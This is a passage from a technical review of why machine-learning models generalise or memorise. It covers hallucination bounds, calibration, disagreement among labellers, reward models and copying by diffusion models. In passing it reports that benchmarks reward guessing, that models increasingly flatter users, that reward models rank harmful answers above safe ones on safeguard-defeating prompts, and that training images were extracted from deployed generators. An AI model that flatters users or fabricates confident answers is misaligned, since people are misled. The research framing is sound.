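A model can avoid hallucinating despite this floor by declining to answer. Suppose the training text always answers the question, but the model says "I don't know" for each of the unseen people. It makes no errors. Because it gives a lot of probability to a reply that real text never contains, δ rises to 0.2 and the bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues note that a database of answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined every other question. However, such a system would model text poorly, and pretraining optimises for modelling text well.

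Further training can teach a model to abstain, though it can also make it less well calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage abstaining. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right improves the expected score. They repeat this criticism in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

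Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. A random guess at a birthday would average −8.97 points.

### Tests and objections

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts that listed actors, title, director, genre and year. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the hallucination rate could stay below the share of facts seen once.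 They also found a positive relationship in fine-tuned transformers. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%, apparently because it made the models overconfident about facts they had learned. The size of these effects varied widely between models and datasets, so the theory predicts the direction of the change better than the rate itself.

Kalai and Vempala also predicted that nothing statistical forces models to invent references, since most publications appear several times in a large body of text. A Stanford study found that by November 2026 the newest models almost never did so, according to the Russian news report *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026). This result fits the prediction but doesn't test it cleanly, because later models may also have learned to abstain or to search the web. Invented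 references still cause trouble in practice. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, object to the definitions in Kalai and Vempala's framework, which has no notion of truth beyond the source of the text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement that is not in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data, and show that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because the framework treats all its training data as true. More data alone do not help as long as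 the model keeps innovating.

That result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but it excludes generalisation by definition. A model that has learned addition also produces unseen statements, and most of them are correct.

Some researchers argue separately, from computability theory, that any language model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues in reply that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of such inputs as small as we like. For arbitrary facts, though, enough data may be impossible to collect, since Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections the share of items seen once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

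### An exact rule that nobody can find efficiently

Kalai and colleagues also consider the question "What is the decryption of h?", where h is a random message encrypted with a secret key. One short rule answers every such question exactly. It consists of a small program and a key of perhaps 128 bits. For a typical modern cipher, two or three messages with their encrypted versions are usually enough data to rule out every wrong key. But there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys to try, and if the cipher is secure, no method of finding the right one is fast enough to be practical.

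An efficient learner that cannot break the cipher can predict decryptions no better than birthdays, and it cannot tell right decryptions from wrong ones much better than chance. If its misclassification rate is (1 − β)/2, where β is close to zero, a calibrated model trained on text that always gives the answer will be wrong with probability at least 1 − β − 2/(M − 1), where M is the number of possible messages. With a million messages and β = 0.001, this bound is about 99.9%.

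A target function with zero Bayes error and a short description is therefore not enough for generalisation. The countable-hypothesis bound guarantees that the decryption rule will work on new messages if training finds it, but does not show whether training can find it. The parities discussed earlier are a milder case, because they are hard to learn by gradient descent but can be found quickly by solving linear equations. The cipher example assumes that the cipher is secure, which nobody has proved for any practical cipher of this kind.

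### When rare examples are worth memorising

Benign overfitting shows that memorising odd examples can be harmless. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it can be necessary for the best possible test accuracy. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that a large share of the examples belong to kinds that are individually rare, such as an unusual breed of dog seen from behind. In his account, the main obstacle to accuracy is often a shortage of examples of these rare kinds rather than label noise.

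Good–Turing reasoning can estimate how often new pictures will belong to kinds seen only once in training. Suppose a training set of 50,000 pictures includes 10,000 kinds that appear once and 4,000 that appear twice. The kinds seen twice account for 8,000 pictures, so if we remove a picture at random, there is a 16% chance that exactly one picture of its kind remains. About 16% of new pictures will therefore belong to kinds seen only once. If nothing else in the data reveals the right label for such a kind, a learner that ignores single examples will get many of those pictures wrong. In Feldman's model, each single example that a learner fails to fit adds the expected frequency of its kind to the test error, here about 0.0016 percentage points.

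Feldman calls a label memorised if the learner predicts it when the example is in the training set but probably wouldn't if the example were left out. If leaving the example out lowers the probability of predicting its label from 95% to 10%, the memorisation score is 0.85. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) developed a practical way to estimate these scores for image networks, along with the influence of each training example on each test example. The networks memorised outliers and mislabelled pictures, but also pictures that significantly improved their accuracy on similar-looking test pictures. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) found that results on language tasks also supported the theory.

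The review *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) points out that a learner has no statistical way to tell a mislabelled example from a useful rare one during training. Fitting both is the best policy as long as a lone label is more likely to be right than the learner's next best guess. This can backfire when labels are very noisy, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also notes.

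Memorising a rare picture helps a model with other pictures of the same kind, but a memorised birthday is useful only when that person comes up again. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also be able to combine memorised rare examples to handle new combinations of their features.

### How much a network can memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation in bits. A model that predicts a text well can be used to compress it, so the number of bits saved shows how much information the model contains about that text. To exclude what the model learned about language in general, the paper subtracts the bits a reference model would save.

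Random strings contain nothing general to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from 2,048 possibilities, for a total of 704 bits. A transformer with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings. With ten times as many strings, it would still store about the same total, or an average of only about 70 bits per string. Across model sizes, capacity averaged about 3.5 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised it only to 3.8.

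The figure depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) contrasts it with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels in another family of transformers. The limit mentioned earlier for linear classifiers is similar, at about two random two-class labels, or 2 bits, per weight.

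Morris and colleagues found that, as they trained models on more real text, memorisation of particular passages rose until the model reached capacity, then fell. Test loss showed double descent, peaking near the point where the information in the data matched the model's capacity. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads to generalisation. On large training sets without duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones.

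Networks don't always have to fill their memory before they generalise, though. Power and colleagues' network for division modulo 97 generalised even though the answers to its training equations took only about 31,000 bits to store. It had about 400,000 weights, so even at 0.78 bits per weight it had room for some 312,000 bits.

### What the three views predict

If deep networks are ordinary statistical models, they should handle patternless data much as other models do, and they largely do. The lower bound on errors doesn't depend on architecture. In both bigram models and transformers, hallucination rose with the share of facts seen only once in training. Transformers also store a few bits per weight, as linear classifiers do. Ciphers are a problem for explanations based only on simplicity, because a rule can have a short description and still be too hard to learn.

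If networks succeed by learning features and algorithms, training on real data should look different from training on noise. Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks can fit random labels. Soon afterwards, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzebski and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, replacing either the labels or the images with noise. Networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorised individual ones, and some kinds of regularisation hindered memorisation without reducing the networks' ability to learn from real data. The prediction held, but a statistical model biased towards simple fits would also learn shared patterns first. Göring and colleagues later found that the kernel changes about as much for shuffled CIFAR-10 labels as for true ones, which also counts against a sharp divide between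 training on real data and training on noise.

If a good score does not determine which rule a network has learned, networks that fit the same random labels perfectly may have little else in common. Gu and Tresp (2019) found this when they compared what different networks had learned in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, and summed it up as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". Networks trained on true labels resembled one another much more closely, so training produces a narrower range of rules when the labels follow a pattern.

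## Inputs with no single right answer: disagreeing labellers, text and preferences

Readers disagree about whether a comment is hateful, a sentence can continue in many ways, and people prefer different answers to the same question. A target function that gives each input one output can't describe these cases, because the same input can have several right outputs. The target distribution P(y | x), the probability of each output given the input, may still follow a pattern, so a model can generalise by predicting the right probabilities for new inputs.

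### Probabilities as the target

Suppose 70 of 100 labellers call a comment hateful. As in the credit example, the best prediction is the true share, p = 0.7, which means log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The average cross-entropy loss is then 0.611 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and no model can do better on this comment without knowing who the labeller is. For any prediction,

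expected loss = entropy of P(y | x) + KL divergence of the prediction from P(y | x)

The entropy, 0.611, is unavoidable, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the avoidable part. Predicting 0.9 raises their sum to 0.765, and predicting 0.99 raises it to 1.389.

Statisticians built logistic regression to estimate such probabilities, and *Nonparametric logistic regression with deep learning* (2024) analyses deep classifiers as estimators of the same kind. It notes that the KL divergence can easily become infinite, which makes guarantees hard to prove. If a model gives "hateful" a probability of 1, a single dissenting label makes the divergence infinite. The paper therefore uses the squared Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two distributions and has an upper limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between a probability of 70% and certainty is 0.16.

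Most training sets have just one label per input. If this comment's only label is "hateful", its training loss keeps falling as the log-odds for that label rise towards infinity. At log-odds of 10, the training loss is 0.00005, but the expected loss on other people's labels is 3.0, and each further unit adds about 0.3. The error rate on those labels stays at 30% throughout, so accuracy doesn't show the problem. A model has to pool similar comments to learn the 0.7 probability from single labels. Logistic regression with few features has to pool them, but a network that interpolates can fit each one separately.

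### Calibration

Of the predictions a calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Suppose every comment divides people 70 to 30, and a network repeats one labeller's answer to each with near-certainty. A second labeller agrees with that answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so the calibration error is about 42 percentage points.

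*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2005 study which found that small networks were well calibrated on two-class tasks, and reports that modern networks no longer are. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate than the older five-layer LeNet, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

The most common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant T before the softmax. Overconfident networks need a T above 1, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains. With two classes, this is equivalent to logistic regression with the network's own score as the only feature and 1/T as its weight. Temperature scaling doesn't change which class is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. But a single constant can only correct overall confidence, and can't identify the comments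 people disagree about.

### Labellers who disagree

Datasets often reduce several people's judgements of an example to the majority label. To find out what this loses, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had 2,571 people classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, collecting about 51 judgements per image (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019). They trained eight convolutional architectures on these images, with either the original labels or the full distribution of human answers, and tested them on the 50,000 images normally used for training. The human distributions raised average accuracy only from 83.5% to 84.5%, but cut cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. On photographs less like the training images, such as zebras in place of horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The networks mainly became much less confident when they were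 wrong.

Peterson and colleagues also fine-tuned networks already trained on CIFAR-10. For one of them, DenseNet, the cross-entropy against human answers was 0.59 after fine-tuning on the original labels, 0.39 with one distribution per class, and 0.32 with a separate distribution for each image. Single labels sampled from the per-image distributions did just as well, at 0.31. This is expected, because averaging the gradient (p − y)x over sampled labels gives the same result as computing it with their average.

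Labellers disagree more about language than about photographs of animals and vehicles. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 464,500 labels, 100 for each item, for a dataset called ChaosNLI. Some of the items come from MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI, in which labellers judge whether one sentence implies another. From these two datasets, they chose items on which only three of the original five labellers had agreed. To screen out careless work, they tested labellers beforehand and included items with obvious answers throughout.

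With 100 labels, the majority answer changed for 25% of the chosen SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Chance alone could produce such rates. If people divide 70 to 30 between two answers and five of them split three to two, there is a 30% chance that the three hold the minority view. Other items had no clear majority. For one pair, the 100 labellers split evenly between "implied" and "neither" on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute was "falling to safety".

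Nie and colleagues then tested language models fine-tuned on over 900,000 sentence pairs. Some of their results for the MNLI items were:

| Predictor | Accuracy against the new majority label | KL divergence from the human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each label | 46% if it always names the commonest label | 0.36 |
| DistilBERT | 51% | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa-base | 59% | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64% | 0.87 |
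| Another 100 people | 86% | 0.04 |

The more accurate models in the table matched the distribution of answers less well, and all of them did worse than giving every answer equal probability. These items were unusually contentious, and the models had trained on only one label per item, but the result still shows that accuracy doesn't measure how well a model matches the spread of human answers. Across the SNLI and MNLI items, accuracy fell from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least, so many of the remaining "errors" were guesses about which answer a divided group favoured.

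Calibration against the majority label has the same weakness, as Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. If 60% of labellers choose one answer and a model gives that answer with complete confidence, its calibration error against the majority label is zero, even though 40% of labellers chose differently. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* to distinguish calibration from the ability to predict disagreement.

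Researchers asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to predict what share of labellers would call a post hateful, find a given emotion in it or prefer one chatbot answer to another. On the most divided items, models trained by reinforcement learning to reason towards checkable answers beat comparable chat models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Reasoning itself probably did not cause this, since asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. Much smaller models fine-tuned on thousands of human judgements still did better on most datasets. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also found that larger language models were more confident and further from human labels in content moderation, though all models became less certain as human disagreement grew.

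Whether P(y | x) is the right target depends on why people disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences in what labellers believe is the right answer from mistakes in how they record it. There may be a single target function beneath the noise if the disagreement comes from carelessness, but each labeller may have a separate one if it comes from interpretation. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found signs of separate functions, since individual labellers favoured different labels and agreed with some colleagues more than others. A model can then achieve a lower loss if it is also given the labeller's identity.

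### The next word

Language modelling involves the same kind of problem at every word, because the target is the distribution of words that might come next. If the next word is equally likely to be any of four, the loss at that point cannot fall below ln 4 = 1.386 nats. If half the positions in a text are like this and the others allow only one word, the average loss cannot fall below 0.693 nats. This minimum is hard to measure for real text because long passages rarely recur, so nobody can count their continuations as Peterson and colleagues counted labels.

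A model that reaches the lowest possible loss can still make false statements, because it is trained to predict what people write. If 70% of texts complete a sentence with a popular myth, the lowest loss comes from giving the myth a probability of 70%. A serious error can also have little effect on the average loss. In an article of 1,000 words, giving the correct year a probability of 1% instead of 90% adds 4.5 nats to the loss on that word, but only 0.0045 nats per word to the average. Even when all the training text is true, the hallucination bounds in the previous section still apply to facts that the text leaves out.

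Low loss tends to make a model's uncertainty informative. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and the share of the largest group is the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of its favoured answer, across all phrasings, would reduce the loss by about 0.02 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, as long as the model can tell which answers it is likely to give before it starts writing. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains, but have only partial proofs that training reaches that point.

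In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models (those with only pretraining), including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. On mathematics, they were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned step by step, which fits the theory because a model often can't predict its answer before working it out. When reasoning this way, the base models were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a small share of the samples.

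Many of the models with further training were overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions and prompted in chat format:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
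|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

On average, tuning added 13.1 points to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7. The tuned models also assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a confidence level reduced the error without retraining.

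The kind of tuning affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The comparison with logistic regression starts to fail here because preference training, unlike cross-entropy, does not necessarily reward a model for matching frequencies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers seldom measure calibration, so nothing in the process ensures that it is preserved. Proposed remedies include label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the other labels, and optimising calibration during fine-tuning. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that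 how well smoothing works may depend on the size of the model and its vocabulary.

### Learning a score from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is logistic regression on the difference between two scores. If the score r is a weighted sum of features, w·φ, the log-odds are w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), with no bias term. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the score difference for each pair is 0.847. The model then predicts that 84% will prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. This prediction relies on the assumption that log-odds add.

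The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty of τ times its KL divergence from the original model. At the optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/τ), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose A and B started out equally likely and 70% of raters prefer A. The model gives A 70% of the time with τ = 1, and 99.98% of the time with τ = 0.1. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) notes that τ is typically small in practice. Preference training can therefore damage calibration even when the reward model correctly represents divided raters, because the language model may almost always give the answer the majority prefers.

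### Raters who want different things

A single score also doesn't show why raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions in the United States. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses one unit of benefit from the information, while each of the others gains ten. The average gain would be 1.2 units, but only 20% of raters would prefer an answer that includes the information, so its score would be 1.39 below that of an answer without it.

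Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context acts like similar, independent noise on every answer. In general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because they show which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

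Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, for example by predicting a mean and a variance, so that a wide spread signals disagreement. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop revealed the difference in criteria, even though the method had no information about which criterion each rater used.

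They also measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to defeat safeguards. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers by their average score, but 13.4% of the time when it ranked them by a pessimistic score near the bottom of each answer's distribution. With the pessimistic score, its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from giving disputed answers lower scores, which would not help the low-income students, because their preferred answer is also disputed.

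### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the last third in the order C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every answer wins two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other, so all three have the same Borda count. The best Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 nats, while the lowest possible loss, reached by predicting the true vote shares, is 0.637. More data or a larger network would not help, because no single score function can reproduce these preferences.

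Logistic regression can still fit these preferences if it has a separate feature for each pair of answers. Log-odds of 0.693 for A over B, B over C and C over A give the correct probability of two thirds for each. The failure comes from assuming that preferences depend on differences between scores. A network that takes both answers as input together does not need that assumption, but its predictions are no longer guaranteed to be consistent from one pair to the next.

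Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a score function can reproduce all the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. In their simulation, about 6% of random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three answers produced a cycle. With many answers, a cycle becomes almost certain if raters draw their rankings independently from certain random models. Real opinions are less random, and a reward model can be useful even if it gets a few pairs wrong, so the theorem doesn't show how much harm cycles do.

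Cycles do occur outside simulations. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked language models by majority vote, where the voters were three measures, such as accuracy, speed and output length, instead of people. It searched many combinations of measures and models and found cycles in 51 of 57 MMLU subjects. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studied cycles in language models' own choices and found that a mixture of several consistent rankings predicted the choices better than one ranking did.

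Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Google DeepMind, drops the score. It estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another, then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against any rival policy. For the three-way cycle, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy mixes answers only if no answer beats every other by majority. If one answer wins each comparison with 51% of the vote, the policy always gives that answer, and the other 49% of raters have no influence.

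## Image generators, where the exact optimum is to copy the training set

An image generator is meant to produce new images that could have come from the same source as its training images, so its target is a probability distribution over images rather than a single right output. Many generators are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from images. Their training loss has an exact minimiser with a simple formula, and a model that reached it could only reproduce its training images.

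### Removing noise step by step

To train a diffusion model, developers take a training image xᵢ, written as a list of pixel values, and add noise to get x = xᵢ + sz. Here z is a list of independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1, and s sets the noise level. The network receives x and s and outputs an estimate f(x) of the clean image. Training minimises the average of |f(x) − xᵢ|² over all images, noise levels and draws of z.

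Generation starts from pure noise, moves the picture a little towards the network's estimate, lowers s and repeats until no noise remains. Different starting noise gives different pictures. In text-to-image models, the network also receives a prompt.

### The exact minimiser

Any training image could have produced a given noisy picture x, but some are more likely sources than others. The probability that noise turns xᵢ into x is proportional to

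wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2s²)

At x, the loss is therefore proportional to Σᵢ wᵢ|f(x) − xᵢ|². Setting its derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives

f*(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The best output, f*(x), is an average of the training images in which those closest to x count most. It approaches the plain average of all the training images when s is very large, and the nearest training image when s is close to zero (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026, *Beyond Sample Copying*).

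Suppose the training set has just two points, −1 and +1. At x = 0.2 with s = 0.5, the weights are exp(−2.88) = 0.056 for −1 and exp(−1.28) = 0.278 for +1, so f* = 0.664. At the same x with s = 0.2, f* = 0.9999. If we lower s from 0.5 to zero in five equal steps, and at each step move x towards f* by the same fraction that s falls, x goes from 0.2 through 0.293, 0.457, 0.638 and 0.819 to 1. Every positive starting point ends at +1 and every negative one at −1.

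The formula is also a softmax regression with one class for each training image. The score of class i is x·xᵢ/s² − |xᵢ|²/2s², and f* is the average of the images weighted by their class probabilities. In the example, the log-odds of +1 are 2x/s² = 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.832.

Diffusion training has only one perfect fit, whereas classification has many, and inductive bias determines which of them a network learns. The diffusion fit is unique because noise can turn any training image into any other picture, however rarely, so the loss determines the best output for every input. Marion and Wu (2026) conclude in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that benign overfitting cannot explain diffusion models, because a model that has fully memorised its data produces only copies.

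A generator must therefore miss the optimum to produce anything new, and whether it does depends on the kind of error it makes. Kaiser and Kollmann analyse a denoiser that treats each training point as if it were blurred by random noise of size δ. In the two-point example, its outputs scatter around −1 and +1. If the training points were photographs far apart, the same error would only produce grainy copies.

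### Two networks that draw the same face

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The networks were U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it again. Both networks in a pair then generated a face from the same starting noise.

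With 1 to 100 training images, each of the two networks produced near-copies of images in its own training set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled a training image but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble images in either training set, and each removed noise equally well from training and test images.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trace this to an inductive bias. Around any picture, the network acts roughly like a filter that keeps strong patterns and shrinks weak ones. Ideally, it would multiply a pattern of strength a by a²/(a² + s²), where s is the strength of the noise. This factor is 0.9 for a pattern three times as strong as the noise and 0.1 for one a third as strong. The networks used patterns of waves that followed the contours of each image. When trained on artificial images for which other patterns were better,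 networks still kept some of these waves and removed noise less well. The bias therefore comes from the network and happens to suit photographs.

### Mosaics of local patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived what a convolutional network would generate if only two constraints kept it from the optimum. One is locality, which means that the output at each pixel depends only on a small window around it. The other is translation symmetry, which means that the network treats every position alike. The best output at a pixel is then

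Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(−|window − patchⱼ|² / 2s²)

where the sum covers every patch of the window's size in every training image, and cⱼ is the patch's central pixel. It is the same formula as before, applied separately to each window. Symmetry alone would allow only shifted copies of whole training images. With locality, distant parts of a picture can come from different images, so the result is a mosaic.

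If the training set is one all-black and one all-white image and the windows are 3 by 3 pixels, every pixel in a finished picture must be black or white and match the majority of its window. Vertical stripes two pixels wide qualify, because six of the nine pixels in each window match the centre, but stripes one pixel wide do not. Two training images therefore allow about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes on an image 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around.

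Kamb and Ganguli compared this formula's images with those of trained networks, one by one, from the same starting noise. They fitted only the window size at each noise level to the networks. Across two architectures and four sets of small images, the median r² between predicted and actual images ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. For the U-Net on CelebA, a version of the formula without translation symmetry predicted best, probably because eyes and mouths appear in about the same place in every photograph.

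The formula also reproduces a familiar fault in networks trained on pictures of clothes, which sometimes generate trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

Many generators also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. For one such network on CIFAR-10, the local formula still reached a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact minimiser. In many cases the network seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, which the theory does not explain.

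*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes a method by Lukoianov and colleagues that derives the windows from correlations between pixels in the data instead of from a trained network. This suggests locality may come partly from the images themselves. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to data made of discrete symbols. With two colours and 3 by 3 windows, there are only 2⁹ = 512 possible patches, so even a small training set can cover most of them. As the window grows to the size of the image, the model goes back to copying its training data.

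### How long it takes to start copying

Whether an image generator copies its training images depends on how long it is trained as well as how many images it is trained on. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets with four million weights on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of faces from CelebA. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

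Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of training set size. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 307,000 steps for 1,024 images and 9.8 million for 32,768. Between these times, the networks generated good new faces. By these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before its pictures were good. Widening the networks shortened both times by the same factor.

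Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the exact minimiser, which changes abruptly between training images when noise is low. In the two-point example, the minimiser's slope at x = 0 is 1/s², which is 4 at s = 0.5 and 100 at s = 0.1. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth version of the minimiser is close to the best denoiser for the whole distribution. They take much longer to learn the sharp details specific to individual training images.

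Marion and Wu also found that copying time grows in proportion to dataset size, using 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. They think this mostly explains why large generators rarely copy, since copying would take longer than anyone trains. What networks learn before that point is less clear. Larger networks began copying sooner but also produced better images beforehand, and a simple ratio of network size to data cannot explain both.

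The two studies leave some doubt about the role of repetition. In Marion and Wu's runs, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying, so copying began after a fixed number of passes over the data. But when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, so that each image was used equally often whatever the size of the set, copying still began later with larger sets. The experiments used different optimisers and batch sizes, and either difference may explain the discrepancy.

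### Copies from deployed generators

Some large generators do copy their training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) recovered over a hundred near-identical training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including company logos and photographs of identifiable people. The researchers generated many images and used an automatic test to pick out likely copies. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) showed that ordinary prompts, written with no intention of extracting data, can also produce memorised content.

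The exact minimiser suggests how this can happen even with a huge training set. Given a prompt, the average includes only the training images with that prompt. If only one image has a certain caption, the minimiser returns that image for that caption at every noise level, however many other images there are. An image that occurs 100 times also counts 100 times in the average. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) cautions that results for class labels, which many images share, may not apply to more specific conditions.

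Researchers were still looking for remedies in 2026. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) intervenes while the image is being generated, because most people who build on a pretrained model cannot change how it was trained. It draws on earlier findings that particular words in a prompt can trigger a copy.

### Three meanings of generalisation

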